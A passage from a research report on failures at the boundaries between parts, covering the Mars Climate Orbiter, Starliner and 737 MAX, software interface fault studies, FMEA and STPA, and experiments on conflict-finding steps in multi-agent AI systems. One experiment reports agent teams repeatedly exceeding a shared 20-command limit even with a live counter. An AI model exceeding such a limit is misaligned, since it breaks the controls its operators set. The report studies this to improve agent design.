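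Mars Climate Orbiter controlled its orientation with spinning flywheels. Sunlight pressing on its lopsided solar panel built up momentum in the wheels. The orbiter regularly fired small thrusters to remove this momentum, and each firing also pushed it slightly off course. A program on the ground calculated the size of each push, and the navigators used the result to estimate the trajectory. According to NASA's *Mars Climate Orbiter Mishap Investigation Board Phase I Report* (1999), the interface document required these figures in newton-seconds, but the program wrote them in pound-seconds. A pound of force is 4.45 newtons, so a push of 44.5 newton-seconds was recorded as 10 and treated as 10 newton-seconds in the trajectory estimate.

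Different people held the facts that could have exposed the error:

| Fact | Who had it | Why it didn't help |
|---|---|---|
| The project had dropped a daily flip that would have limited the build-up in the wheels | Systems engineers | Nobody told the navigators, who saw 10 to 14 times as many firings as they expected |
| The orbiter also calculated the pushes itself, in the right units, and sent the results to Earth | Spacecraft engineers | The navigators learned of this only long after launch |
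| The ground program's figures looked too small | Navigators, from April 1999 | They relied on email instead of the formal system for reporting anomalies |
| One method of tracking kept placing the orbiter's path closer to Mars than the others did | Navigators | Nobody resolved the discrepancy |

Navigators can directly measure a spacecraft's speed only along the line between it and Earth. Most of each push was at right angles to that line, so they couldn't directly measure most of its effect. For the first four months, they also couldn't use the ground program's files because the files had too many format errors.

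In September 1999, the navigators of the Mars Climate Orbiter aimed for a closest approach of 226 km above Mars. Over the next week their estimate fell to between 150 and 170 km, and an hour before arrival it was as low as 110 km. The orbiter could survive down to about 80 km, but later calculations put its actual closest approach at 57 km. Four days after losing the signal, the navigators consulted the spacecraft engineers about the discrepancies, and within two more days the teams had found the error, a mismatch of units. It was easy to find once the two teams compared notes, which they could have done months earlier.

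Under the strict definition that Xia and colleagues used for STALE, the units error isn't an interaction, because the ground program was wrong by itself, as anyone who checked it against the interface document would have seen. The case does show that writing down the assumptions between parts isn't enough, since this one was written down correctly and available to both sides, and still nobody enforced it. The facts in the table are stronger examples of lost interactions. The dropped flip mattered to the navigators only because of how they modelled the thrusters, and the engineers who dropped it had no particular reason to think about that.

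NASA's board found little sign that anyone had run the obvious check, an end-to-end test of the ground program. An early comparison with the orbiter's own figures might also have caught the error. But the navigators had joined the project shortly before launch, after the design reviews and software tests, and their group was running three missions at once. In a statement in SpaceRef's *Mars Climate Orbiter Team Finds Likely Cause of Loss*, NASA blamed the error itself less than the failure of its systems engineering and checks to detect it. This seems fair, since unit errors are inevitable and JPL had kept responsibility for catching them.

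### Boeing Starliner

In December 2019, Boeing launched its Starliner capsule on an uncrewed test flight to the International Space Station. Soon after separating from its Atlas V rocket, the capsule failed to fire its thrusters as planned to reach the right orbit, and it never got to the station. SpaceNews reported that the mission clock was off by 11 hours because the software had set it at the wrong point in the countdown.

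Before the flight, according to Aerospace America, Boeing sent electronics loaded with the capsule's software to the rocket maker's site in Denver to test how the capsule and rocket would work together during launch. But the wrong clock time caused problems after launch, at the first manoeuvre that depended on it. Tests of separate phases can easily miss a fault like this. If the launch test ends before anything uses the clock, and the orbital test starts with the clock already set correctly, both will pass.

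A test that ran from the countdown into orbit would have covered both the setting of the clock and its first important use. Members of NASA's safety advisory panel were surprised to learn that Boeing had not done a full end-to-end test, according to *Boeing defends Starliner space capsule ground tests after problematic debut flight*. In this report's terms, the interaction was unassigned, because no test followed the clock from one phase to the next.

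While the capsule was still in orbit, engineers reread code that had already passed Boeing's checks and found a second error. The software had the wrong configuration for some thrusters on the service module, the section the capsule discards before landing, so the module could have hit the capsule after separation. Aviation Week's *Starliner Gives Boeing A Hard Lesson In How Not To Verify Software* quotes a panel member, the former flight director Paul Hill, who thought the error could have destroyed the spacecraft. The engineers might not have reread the code so closely if the first part of the flight had gone well.

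Boeing was responsible for the software and NASA for overseeing Boeing. Douglas Loverro, then head of NASA's human spaceflight directorate, accepted part of the blame, calling NASA's oversight "insufficient" (Insurance Journal, *NASA Says Software Errors May Have Doomed Boeing Starliner Flight Test*, 2020). A joint review made 80 recommendations (AVweb, *NASA, Boeing Complete Starliner Orbital Flight Test Review*). The actions NASA listed include end-to-end tests on simulators that closely resemble the real system, and a check of the software whenever the hardware design changes. Boeing ran such tests before the second flight, and its programme manager told SciTechDaily that the tests had made the team very confident in the software.

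### The 737 MAX

The Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) is software in the Boeing 737 MAX's flight computer that pushes the nose down by tilting the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail. Boeing added it to make the aircraft handle acceptably in tight turns at high speed, then extended it to low speeds after test flights showed unacceptable behaviour near a stall. A 737 MAX crashed in Indonesia in October 2018 and another in Ethiopia in March 2019, both shortly after takeoff.

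The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) asked experts from its own staff, NASA and nine other aviation authorities to review how it had certified the flight controls. The Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019) directly addresses what happens when people assess a system in pieces. Preliminary evidence suggested that both accidents involved an interaction between MCAS and the sensors that measure the angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the air. The sensors were unchanged from the previous 737.

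Rules for certifying a modified aircraft require the manufacturer to assess each change and the areas it affects. MCAS was a change that depended on the sensors but didn't affect them. A wrong sensor reading could make MCAS push the nose down, yet the sensors fell outside the assessment even if everyone followed the rule correctly. Members of the review recommended adding a third category, areas *affecting* a change. This small addition would have covered the most important connection, the one from the sensors to MCAS.

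Boeing's analysis of pilot response had a similar gap. It assumed that a pilot would notice an unwanted MCAS command within one second and respond within another three. MCAS moves the stabiliser at 0.27 degrees per second, so the stabiliser would move about 1.1 degrees in four seconds, which a pilot should be able to handle, but 2.7 degrees in ten. The review found no studies to support the four-second figure, which came from FAA guidance for test pilots who know what is about to go wrong. A faulty sensor that triggered MCAS could also set off other cockpit warnings at the same time, and Boeing had not adequately considered how these might distract the crew and slow their response.

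Boeing also took a number out of context in one of its probability calculations. It had to show that a hazardous MCAS failure had a probability of no more than one in ten million. Boeing multiplied the failure's probability by a one-in-a-thousand chance of the aircraft being in a certain part of its range of speeds and manoeuvres, so the failure itself could have a probability of up to one in ten thousand. Members of the review thought the one-in-a-thousand figure was meant for choosing test flights, not for this calculation.

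The FAA received information about MCAS in fragments, which went to "disconnected groups within the process". The people who decided what training pilots needed were not fully aware of it, partly because Boeing had removed it from the draft manual for flight crews. Boeing's engineers had spread the safety analysis over several documents and reused parts of the previous 737's analysis. Nobody had assessed MCAS as one complete function, from the sensor through the software and the stabiliser to the pilots. The review considered such an assessment the missing check, together with a test of the pilots' workload with all the warnings active.

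It was harder to tell who was responsible for the whole aircraft than it had been for Mars Climate Orbiter. Boeing was responsible for a safe design and the FAA for approving it, but the FAA had delegated much of the approval work to a unit of about 1,500 people inside Boeing. The FAA office overseeing that unit had 45 people, 24 of them engineers. The FAA at first reserved the safety documents related to MCAS for its own staff to review, then delegated those too. The review could not establish whether Boeing had an independent safety group to coordinate the safety analyses, since each system's designers also assessed its safety.

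Boeing had an internal analysis of single and multiple failures across the whole aircraft. The FAA didn't require Boeing to submit it, although European regulators had recommended that it should. Boeing was therefore already using a method for finding interactions, which weakens the claim that analyzing the whole aircraft would have been enough to make the MAX safe. Such an analysis also has to include the right assumptions about the parts, and the people who approve the design have to see it.

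The reviewers believed that more FAA involvement would probably have led to a safer design. Their judgement was informed, but they made it after two crashes, when they knew where to look.

### Counting interface faults

Ordinary software faults are less dramatic than accidents, but they are numerous enough to count. *Software Faults in Evolving a Large, Real-Time System* (Perry and Stieg, 1992) reports that interface faults made up 49% of the design and coding faults in one release of an AT&T system with more than a million lines of code. It also gives figures from two earlier studies. Dewayne Perry and Michael Evangelist found that 68% of the faults in a large real-time system were interface faults, and Victor Basili and Barry Perricone found 39% in a medium-sized system.

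All three studies count a fault as an interface fault if it involves something a module uses from outside itself. This definition covers much more than interactions between modules. A programmer who calls another module's function incorrectly has caused an interface fault, even if the function's documentation is clear and a reviewer could find the mistake by reading only the calling module. Perry and Stieg also sorted faults only roughly into interface and implementation faults, based on their type, so their 49% includes errors in allocating memory and handling exceptions.

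Their more detailed categories allow a narrower estimate. Four of them are reasonably close to interactions as defined here:

| Type of fault | Share of design and coding faults | Easy to reproduce | Took more than five days to fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unexpected dependencies on other parts | 8.0% | 78% | 38% |
| Changes that someone didn't know about or that were happening at the same time | 4.9% | 65% | 14% |
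| Unexpected dependencies on work in other releases | 4.4% | 70% | 32% |
| Race conditions, where parts share data with the wrong timing | 4.3% | 12% | 28% |
| All design and coding faults | 100% | 67.5% | 22% |

With a fifth, tiny category for "unknown interactions", these make up about 22% of the design and coding faults. Design and coding faults were only 29% of all the problems people reported, and the rest included duplicates, faults in the test equipment and false alarms. The share of interactions could therefore be 49%, 22% or 6%, depending on the definition and the total used. None of these figures is wrong, but quoting the 68% from the earlier study as the share of failures caused by splitting work would badly overstate that share.

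Except for race conditions, most of these faults were easy to reproduce once a test had exposed them. Unexpected dependencies were easier than average to reproduce but took longer than average to fix, presumably because the repair involved several parts and the people who owned them. The orbiter's units error was similarly easy to find, taking two days once the two teams talked.

The programmers who had fixed the faults also reported the underlying causes. They attributed 25% of faults to an incomplete or missing design and 18% to "lack of knowledge", which the questionnaire defined as something the programmer needed to know but "did not know that I needed to know". A subagent with a fresh context is often in this position. But these two causes were about as common among implementation faults as among interface faults, so they don't explain why faults occur at boundaries. By contrast, incomplete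 or missing requirements caused only about 5% of the faults, but roughly 80% of those were interface faults.

Colyer (2017), in *Analyzing software requirements errors in safety-critical embedded systems*, summarises a 1993 study by Robyn Lutz of the errors that engineers found during integration and system testing of software for two spacecraft, Voyager and Galileo. Lutz classed 87 errors in Voyager's software and 122 in Galileo's as safety-related, meaning that they could have had significant or catastrophic effects. All 209 remained when the engineers began putting the parts together, and the tests caught them before the software was in use. Colyer points out that this can be read as a success. It suggests that a project can produce many dangerous errors in its parts and still do well if it tests the whole.

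However, Lutz and Mikulski argue in *Ongoing Requirements Discovery in High-Integrity Systems* that engineers keep discovering requirements for complicated systems with many interacting parts after those systems are in use. Similarly, 4% of the problems in the release Perry and Stieg studied were left over from previous releases. Some of these may have been impossible to find earlier, because only a change in how people used the system had exposed them.

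### Why these records don't give a rate

Accident reports can't show how often a given problem leads to failure, because they cover only the failures. NASA's board examined a mission that failed, and no board counted the undisclosed design changes, unanswered emails and unresolved discrepancies on missions that reached Mars safely. There were probably quite a few. If so, these problems are weaker evidence of danger than they look in an accident report, where each one seems to lead to the crash.

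Aviation has good statistics on crashes. The letter that introduces the 737 MAX review gives a worldwide average of one fatal airliner crash for every 2.5 to 3 million flights. But that is the rate at which all the protections fail together, from design reviews to the pilot's reactions. Design teams must overlook interactions far more often than that, and nobody can calculate how often from the crash rate without knowing how many overlooked interactions were harmless or were found in time.

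The share of accidents caused by overlooked interactions between parts depends on what counts as the cause. NASA's board named one root cause for the loss of the Mars Climate Orbiter, the use of the wrong units, and eight contributing causes, including poor communication, thin staffing and inadequate training. The same accident can accurately be described as a coding error, an overlooked interaction or a management failure. The accidents in this section are also famous partly because they are such clear examples, so they can show how interactions get overlooked but not how often.

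Defect records cover more cases than accident investigations but omit faults at both ends of a project. AT&T's tracking system recorded problems only from the testing phase onwards, so it missed conflicts that programmers noticed during design and settled among themselves. Defect records also can't include faults that no test or user ever exposed. These omissions make a project look better at avoiding interactions than it was, both at the start and at the finish.

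Perry and Stieg acknowledge further problems with their data. About two-thirds of the questionnaires came back. The answers were voluntary and anonymous, and management didn't allow anyone to check them. Programmers filled in the questionnaires from memory, one to nine months after fixing the fault, and had to choose a single type from a list of 22. A fault with a cause on each side of an interface doesn't fit that form well.

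### Looking for interactions on purpose

The AT&T programmers also chose, from a list, what would have prevented each fault. For unexpected dependencies, the most popular answer was an informal walk-through in which people work out how the program's processes and data affect one another. They chose this for 29% of such faults, compared with 28% for templates for requirements and designs and 14% for formal interface specifications. The programmers had just spent days fixing such faults, but these are opinions given in hindsight, and the study did not test whether a walk-through would have found the faults.

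Safety engineers have turned that conversation into formal methods. In the traditional one, *failure modes and effects analysis* (FMEA), analysts go through a system component by component and list the ways each can fail, the effect of each failure, how serious and how likely it is, and how anyone would notice. For an angle-of-attack sensor, analysts might write that it can stick at a high value, which would send the flight computer a wrong angle and set off certain warnings.

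*System-Theoretic Process Analysis* (STPA), which the MIT engineer Nancy Leveson developed, starts from control instead of components. Its basic unit is a loop in which a controller gives commands to some process and receives feedback about the result. Applied to MCAS, with the facts from the 737 MAX review, an analysis could go like this:

1. Name the loss to avoid and the dangerous conditions that can lead to it. The loss is a crash, and one dangerous condition is an aircraft that pitches down close to the ground.
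2. Draw the loop. MCAS commands the stabiliser, the stabiliser changes the aircraft's pitch, the sensor measures the angle of attack, and the reading goes back to MCAS. The pilots form a second loop, because they can move the same stabiliser with electric switches or a hand wheel.
3. For each command, ask how it could be dangerous. STPA has four standard questions, which the table below applies to the command "nose down".
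4. For each dangerous command, ask why a controller might give it, or why the rest of the loop might fail to correct it.
5. Turn the answers into requirements for the design.

| How a command can be dangerous | "Nose down" from MCAS |
|---|---|
| The controller doesn't give it when it is needed | The nose rises towards a stall and MCAS does nothing |
| The controller gives it when it isn't needed | MCAS pushes the nose down during a normal climb |
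| The command comes too early, too late or in the wrong order | MCAS acts after the pilots have already begun to lower the nose |
| The command stops too soon or lasts too long | MCAS keeps going until the stabiliser overpowers the elevator, the surface that the pilots move with the control column |

In the second row, MCAS might push the nose down in a normal climb because the sensor reports too high an angle. The pilots are the other controller, so the analysts would next ask why the pilots might not correct this. The same sensor fault may have set off several warnings, their manual may not mention MCAS, and they may need more than four seconds to respond. From this the analysts could derive at least three requirements: MCAS must compare sensors before acting, it must have a limit on how far it can move the stabiliser, and someone must test the pilots' response with every warning active.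 The version of MCAS that the FAA certified did not compare sensors and had no such limit.

FMEA can also find this danger if the analysts follow the effects of a wrong sensor reading far enough, through MCAS to the stabiliser and the pilots. But the sensor's row in the FMEA table was complete before MCAS existed. It stays correct only if someone reopens it when another team adds a function that uses the sensor, and people are unlikely to do that for a component that hasn't changed. In STPA, whoever analyses MCAS has to ask where its feedback comes from, so the analysis includes the sensor even if it isn't new.

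The other difference is that FMEA starts with something breaking. The orbiter's ground program worked as coded and produced correct figures in pounds. The price cache and the bulk update also work as intended, and a list of ways each could fail might never include the case where both are working as intended. In STPA, analysts examine a controller's model of the process it controls. For the orbiter, they would ask how the navigators' estimate of a push could differ from the real push, and mismatched units are one natural answer.

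FMEA has advantages too. It starts from a parts list, so analysts can tell when they have covered everything on it, and it connects easily to data on how often components fail. STPA starts from a diagram that the analysts draw themselves. If they leave out a connection because they don't know about it, the rest of the analysis will miss it too, a weakness Simon also saw in outlines.

### Comparing the methods fairly

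STPA's success in the example above deserves little weight, because the example uses facts that two crashes made widely known. Anyone who draws the loop today will include the sensor and worry about the pilots' workload, and a careful FMEA would also include both. Showing that a method could have found the cause of a famous accident is therefore weak evidence that it would have done so beforehand.

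Counting the hazards each method finds is not much better. STPA has analysts ask four questions about every command in every loop, so it produces long lists. Some entries will be duplicates or trivial, and someone has to decide which ones count. If supporters of one method make that decision, or if they are the only people in the comparison with much practice, the result is weak evidence about the method. Analysts with more time can also find more hazards, much as extra tokens can make a team of agents look better than a single agent.

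In a fair comparison, equally trained analysts would study the same system for the same number of hours. Researchers would score them on faults they couldn't have known about, either planted ones or ones that came to light only later. The researchers would also count false alarms, since a project that has to investigate hundreds of harmless interactions may miss the serious one. A study of students working on a small textbook system could meet most of these conditions. But one person can keep a simple control loop in mind without any method, so the results might not carry over to an aircraft with hundreds of connected functions.

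Good component work is not enough. Atherton (2005), in *System Theoretic Framework for Assuring Safety and Dependability*, a thesis that Leveson supervised, notes that engineers still found many design and requirements errors in jet-engine controls, both during development and afterwards, even though the industry had a strong safety culture and a good record. This is a reason to try a method aimed at the whole system, but it is not evidence that the method works.

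### What carries over to AI agents

The orbiter's navigators were in much the same position as a subagent with a fresh context. They joined late, received files without knowing how they were produced, and assumed that the spacecraft was like an earlier one. They also had a written specification that another team hadn't followed. Like the navigators, an agent that receives a table of figures from another agent has reason to ask about the units but probably tends not to.

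The certification rule has an even closer parallel in code review. An agent that reviews a code change usually gets the change and perhaps the code it affects. As with the 737's sensors, the danger may come from unchanged code that affects the change. One sentence in the brief can ask the reviewer to check both the code the change affects and the code that affects it, and this check seems as useful for software as for aircraft.

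Other causes of these accidents apply less well to AI agents. The orbiter's navigation group was understaffed, and the 737 MAX review reported signs of undue pressure on Boeing employees doing certification work for the FAA. Agents don't get tired or worry about contradicting a manager, and a developer can add another reviewer for the price of some tokens. Reforms that mainly protect people who raise concerns may therefore help less with agents, which more typically fail to notice the problem at all.

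Engineers also have some advantages over agents. The navigators worked on the same spacecraft for months, kept seeing inconsistent numbers, and eventually asked the right people. A typical subagent stops after returning its report, so it has no later chance to notice a discrepancy. Physical systems also keep producing evidence from outside the team. The tracking data showed that something was wrong regardless of how the teams had divided the work, whereas evidence that a research report has missed a connection may never appear. An aircraft also has a parts list, a wiring diagram and a defined set of commands that an analyst can start from. An open research question has no equivalent, so it is hard to draw the loops in advance.

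Agents are much easier to study than engineering projects. An agent's log can record everything it read and sent, whereas accident investigators have to reconstruct who knew what from interviews and old emails. Researchers can also rerun agents with one step changed, while nobody can fly Mars Climate Orbiter again with an extra reviewer. For example, they can keep the same subagent reports, run the final step with and without an explicit search for conflicts, and count the conflicts found each time.

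## Trials of a step that looks for conflicts between finished parts

Heng has run something close to that experiment on the task of matching names across vocabularies. Other researchers have tested agents that reconcile finished reports, check disagreements or act on them. These steps differ a good deal, so the full procedure comes before the results.

### The procedure

A tension-extraction step could go like this:

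1. Collect the subagents' results and the original task in one place.
2. For each result, list what it claims and what it takes for granted about the other parts.
3. Compare the lists, looking for claims that contradict each other, claims that break another part's assumption, and shared limits that the parts exceed together.
4. Write down each conflict, with the parts involved and the reason they don't fit.
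5. Give the list to someone who can settle it, such as the lead agent, the subagents or a person.

For the price cache and the bulk update, the second step might produce this:

| Part | Claims | Takes for granted |
|---|---|---|
| Cache | Lookups return a stored price, which `update_price` clears | Nothing else changes prices |
| Bulk update | Writes many prices straight to the database | Lookups read the database |

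The two claims don't contradict each other, so a model that compared only the claims would find nothing wrong. But each claim breaks the other part's assumption. Neither programmer wrote those assumptions down, so whoever runs the step has to work them out, which is probably the hardest part of the procedure.

Comparing two results at a time isn't enough, as the three budget requests and the customer lists showed. Heng measured how much such checks miss by flipping one same-or-different label in each of 600 small networks. Checks of single links or pairs found none of the errors. Checking every loop of up to six links found 66% of them and took about 15 comparisons on a network without errors. One check of the whole network found them all and took about four comparisons.

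The whole-network check takes so little computation because same-or-different labels combine by a fixed rule. There is no such rule for combining paragraphs of prose, so for research reports the comparison depends on a model's judgement.

### What merge prompts ask for

A system can easily merge findings without a step that looks for conflicts between them. *SPD-RAG* (Akay, Kartal and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that answers questions about a set of documents by giving each document its own subagent. A lead agent, which can't see the documents, writes one list of things to extract. Every subagent searches its document for them, and another model merges the findings.

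The merge prompt instructs the model to follow the lead agent's instructions, discard anything that doesn't help answer the question, keep exact numbers and caveats, and remove repetition. It doesn't mention contradictions. It also includes the rule "Do NOT invent or infer facts not present in the findings". This is a sensible protection against made-up facts, but an interaction isn't present in any single finding, so a model that follows the rule literally may leave it out. The lead agent could ask the merging model to report contradictions, but it writes its instructions before anyone has read the documents.

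On 102 questions about financial reports and academic papers, with GPT-5 as the grader, this system averaged 58.1 points out of 100. A single model that read every document averaged 68.0 but cost more than two and a half times as much. The merge prompt may have little to do with the gap, because the subagents ran on a weaker model than the single reader, and the system scored 12 points lower even on questions that depend on finding one fact. On the 15 questions that involved comparing documents, the two scored almost the same (42.2 against 42.7). Akay and colleagues suggest this is because the subagents had already extracted the same few figures from each document. They didn't try a different merge prompt, so the effect of leaving out contradictions on the scores is unknown.

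By contrast, *MAVEN* (Yao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) makes resolving contradictions part of the merge. Several agents first give quick answers to a question. A planning agent looks for contradictions among the answers and adds checks to the plan. The system then writes three drafts: one general, one looking for risks and one focused on data. A synthesising agent notes where the drafts agree, resolves their contradictions based on the strength of the evidence, and writes a single draft.

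All of MAVEN's drafts answer the same question, so its contradictions are between rival answers rather than between parts of a task. It also settles contradictions while writing, so it doesn't produce a list of them for anyone to check. Yao and colleagues didn't test the search for contradictions separately. When they removed the quick answers, accuracy on one set of 300 questions fell from 96.3% to 93.7%, but this removed both the comparison and the answers it relied on.

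### A conflict that no pair reveals

Heng's trial does isolate the check. Its tasks come from a public competition in which programs match terms across seven vocabularies for describing academic conferences. In a typical conflict, a chain of individually plausible matches equates "author" with "author of a paper" in a vocabulary that lists them separately. Heng chose 40 sets of candidate matches with a conflict that can't be found by looking at only two vocabularies, plus 20 sets without one, and fixed the design before running any scored trials.

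In one arrangement, a single agent saw all the candidates and decided which to keep. In the others, a separate agent handled each pair of vocabularies and saw only that pair, and the system then merged the agents' decisions. All the agents ran on gpt-6-sol. Accuracy is the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and falls when a list includes wrong matches or leaves out right ones.

| Arrangement | Tasks with a conflict left, out of 40 | Mean F1 |
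|---|---|---|
| One agent sees everything | 0 | 0.803 |
| Split agents, no check | 9 | 0.796 |
| Split agents, check of each pair | 9 | 0.796 |
| Split agents, check of the whole network | 0 | 0.774 |

Agents working on separate parts left a conflict in 9 of the 40 tasks (22.5%, with a 95% interval of 12% to 38%). They avoided a conflict in the other 31 without seeing the whole problem, presumably because they rejected a link in the chain for other reasons. The pairwise check flagged nothing, while the network check found all nine conflicts and flagged none of the 20 clean sets.

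The network check raised no false alarms because it is a program that applies an exact rule: two terms in one vocabulary can't be the same. A language model comparing reports has no such guarantee. The single agent's instructions also stated the rule it had to enforce, an advantage that real lead agents often lack. Its perfect record shows that a strong model can find this kind of conflict when it has all the evidence and knows what to look for.

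### Why finding a conflict doesn't repair it

The last row of the table has the fewest conflicts but also the lowest accuracy. The merged lists were more accurate with the conflicts left in than after the repair.

The system sent each conflicting chain to every agent responsible for one of its links, and each agent dropped its own link. This removed 47 links to settle nine conflicts, although one well-chosen link per conflict would have been enough. If the other 31 tasks were unaffected, F1 fell by about 0.10 in each of the nine tasks with a conflict.

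In the customer lists, for example, following the chain from Acme to Acme Holdings shows that at least one match is wrong, but not which one. Any of the three matches could be the mistake, so the cautious choice for each agent is to withdraw its own. If all three do so, they remove the conflict but may also discard two correct matches.

The links alone are enough to find a conflict, but repairing it requires evidence about which link is wrong. In the competition's 2025 results, 41.7% of the links in conflicting chains were missing from the reference answers, compared with 27.0% of other links. A link in a conflict is therefore more suspect than other links, but most links in conflicts were still in the reference answers. Looking for the smallest repair doesn't show which link is wrong either, because the customer example has three equally small repairs, at least two of which may be wrong.

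Judgement about the whole seems to help. The single agent with the full view did better on 26 tasks, while an automatic method that removes the weakest link did better on 10. Heng suggests giving each conflict to one arbiter instead of to every agent involved, but hasn't tested this. That arbiter would need to see both the links and the evidence behind them.

### A reconciling agent for incident reports

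The step looks much better in a study from the heating and cooling company Trane Technologies, but the evidence is weaker. In *Toward Epistemic Stability*, Freeman, Kicklighter and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5 write a report on an invented failure of a company's business software. The scenario had six symptoms, including a full database connection pool, a server out of memory and three failed overnight jobs. Four agents worked in sequence. The first named the root cause, the second ranked the damage, the third planned the repair, and the fourth wrote the post-mortem. A fifth agent, the reconciler, then received the original scenario and all four outputs. It had to find discrepancies, such as a repair that didn't match the root cause, and write one consistent report.

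GPT-5 also served as the judge. It compared each report with one from a single agent that had done all four jobs, and rated it better, the same or worse on accuracy, clarity and directness:

| Method | Runs | Better | Same | Worse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four agents | 100 | 80 | 19 | 1 |
| Four agents and a reconciler | 10 | 10 | 0 | 0 |

If the reconciler made no difference and the true rate was still 80%, ten out of ten would happen about 11% of the time. All the runs also used the same incident, so they show how much the model's output varies on that incident but not how well the method works on others.

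Freeman and colleagues also did not count the contradictions that the reconciler found or missed, and it may have won for other reasons. According to the published procedure, the four-agent chain returned only its post-mortem, while the reconciler's report had all four sections, which a judge could easily prefer. In the same study, a method that did not look for conflicts between parts also scored ten out of ten on a different task. It had a model list three flaws in its own draft and then rewrite it, so this judge may simply give revised drafts higher scores.

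Freeman and colleagues acknowledge most of these limits. They didn't measure the reconciler's overhead, which includes at least one extra call to the model with four reports as input.

### Checking disagreements as they arise

*ExComm* (2026) describes a system that looks for conflicts during the work instead of at the end. Four agents attempt the same problem in parallel. After each step, a consistency module collects their current claims and lists any factual conflicts between them. It then investigates the conflicts with tools such as a code interpreter and sends its conclusion only to the agents involved. In one example, one agent gives 72 as the largest two-digit number divisible by both 6 and 8, and another gives 96. The module tests both numbers and reports that 96 is right.

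The idea rests on an analysis of such agents' errors. Three language models acting as critics classified 71.5% of errors in competition mathematics, and 67.0% in general assistant tasks, as conflicting with another agent's beliefs at the time. The rest were errors that all the agents shared or that no other agent had mentioned.

These rates probably don't carry over to split tasks. Four agents working on one problem often need the same fact, so a mistake by one of them tends to show up as a disagreement. When each agent has a different part, a mistake may not contradict anything the others said, just as the programmers of the cache and the bulk update never made competing statements.

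The researchers added the parts of their system one at a time and measured accuracy by majority vote, averaged over three runs with Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. The last row adds a separate module that steers the agents towards different approaches:

| System | 2024 mathematics problems | Hardest assistant tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Four independent agents | 65.3% | 9.0% |
| With the consistency module | 68.3% | 8.0% |
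| Corrections added as suggestions, not replacements | 71.4% | 9.3% |
| With the module for different approaches | 72.5% | 14.8% |

The consistency module alone raised the mathematics score by three points, about one problem out of 30, and lowered the score on the assistant tasks by one point. It worked better when its corrections didn't overwrite the agents' own beliefs. Even then, the share of mathematical errors that agents went on to correct rose only from 32.6% to 33.6%. Adding the last module raised it to 50.6%. Most of the improvement in recovering from errors therefore came from changing how the agents worked rather than from comparing their beliefs.

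The module can also be wrong. In one case it confused two units and suggested changing a valid calculation. Because this was only a suggestion, the agents could compare it with their own work, and they answered correctly. The researchers don't report how often such false alarms occur.

The full system with four agents was only slightly more accurate than eight independent agents, scoring 66.5% against 66.0% in mathematics and 32.6% against 30.6% on the assistant tasks. It took longer, with a median of 10.5 minutes per problem against 7.9, but cost less in the mathematics comparison. A developer who can afford to run more independent agents could get much of the same benefit that way.

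### When the agent already knows there is a conflict

A list of conflicts is useful only if someone acts on it. *CLASHarness* (Lai, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) tests whether agents can do this, using 600 computer tasks in which other agents' messages contradict each other or the state of the system. For example, one agent might report from old data that a software update has succeeded, while a live dashboard shows it failing. The instructions tell the agent being tested that the accounts conflict, but not which is right. It has to find out, often from an image, and may then have to undo a change, release a lock on a shared file or hand the task to another agent.

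The best of 15 models, GPT-6 Astra, completed 28.7% of the tasks, though it passed 66.8% of the individual checks. A program ran about a third of the checks as exact tests. A language model judged each of the others three times, and the majority verdict was used. Lai and colleagues compared these verdicts with those of other models, but not with human judgements.

To separate understanding a conflict from fixing it, they compared tasks that required a repair with tasks that required only an investigation:

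| Scenarios | Repair required | Investigation only |
|---|---|---|
| 12 scenarios with both kinds of task | 11.0% completed | 28.1% completed |
| 8 control scenarios, same positions in the sequence, no repair | 20.4% completed | 19.3% completed |

Requiring a repair lowered the success rate by about 18 points after adjusting for the controls. The 95% interval runs from 7 to 29 points, but an exact test gives a *p*-value of 0.052, just above the usual 0.05 threshold. The comparison covers 9,000 attempts, but they come from only 20 scenarios.

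Part of the drop may also come from the scoring, because an agent fails the whole task if it misses one required check, and a repair adds steps that can go wrong. The gap in the average share of checks passed was only 7.9 points, which could be chance. But even the best models failed more than 58% of the closing actions, such as releasing a lock.

The agents knew about the conflict from the start, so the experiment can't show whether they would have noticed it unprompted. Every task contained a conflict, so it also can't show how often agents would "repair" something that was already fine. The cost per completed task ranged from $0.72 with GPT-5.6 Luna to $39.54 with Gemini 3.5 Flash, which often used all its allowed steps without finishing.

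Heng found a similar gap between knowing and acting in a simpler setting. Each team of agents shared a limit of 20 commands. Without a counter, all five teams exceeded it. When the agents could see a live count, the median fell from 70 commands to 29, but four of the five teams still exceeded the limit. When the system refused the 21st command, no team exceeded the limit, and the teams made about as much progress on the task. Fixed quotas for each agent also worked. An earlier version of the refusal had made no difference because it counted the wrong quantity.

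But agents can respond well to a more specific warning. In another of Heng's tests, a customer-service agent changed something on a customer's phone account, and the experiment then silently undid the change. Agents with ordinary policy checks believed the job was done and succeeded in only one of 15 runs. With a single notice that the change no longer held, they redid it in all 15. The notice identified the exact problem, and the remedy was something the agent had just done, whereas Lai and colleagues' agents had to work out both what was true and how to fix the problem. A list that includes the affected part and a proposed action for each conflict might therefore work better than one that only describes the conflicts, but nobody has compared the two.

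### Can the step find what the summaries left out?

A step that reads only the subagents' reports can't find a conflict if half of it never reached them. Heng tested a stripped-down version of this problem with a log of 60 changes that three teams made to a shared setting. The agent had to name the current version. With the whole log visible, it was right in all 40 tasks. With the last change hidden, three answers were equally possible, so guessing would give about 13 correct answers out of 40:

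| What the agent had, with the last change hidden | Correct |
|---|---|
| Low, medium or high reasoning effort | 12, 17 and 14 of 40 |
| A second agent to verify the answer | 13 of 40 |
| A vote among five attempts | 13 of 39 |
| A tool that couldn't read the hidden change | 13 of 40 |
| A tool that could read it | 40 of 40 |
| One sentence stating the current version | 40 of 40 |

Access to the missing fact helped, but more thought and more reviewers didn't. In a repeat with other models, Claude Haiku 5.5 gave the version from before the hidden change in 76 of 80 tasks, rather than guessing at random. A lead agent may likewise assume that whatever a report doesn't mention hasn't changed.

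The objection is therefore right about dropped interactions, but it doesn't make the step useless. Zhang and colleagues' legal documents give a rough idea of how much the step could help. With required delegation, a perfect step working from the reports alone could have raised the number of flagged conflicts from 58 to 107, more than the 71 that single agents flagged. Most of the additional conflicts are ones whose two figures arrived in separate reports. The lead agents caught only 17.1% of conflicts of this kind. But no step limited to the reports could have recovered the 194 cases in which the subagents had read both figures but didn't pass both on.

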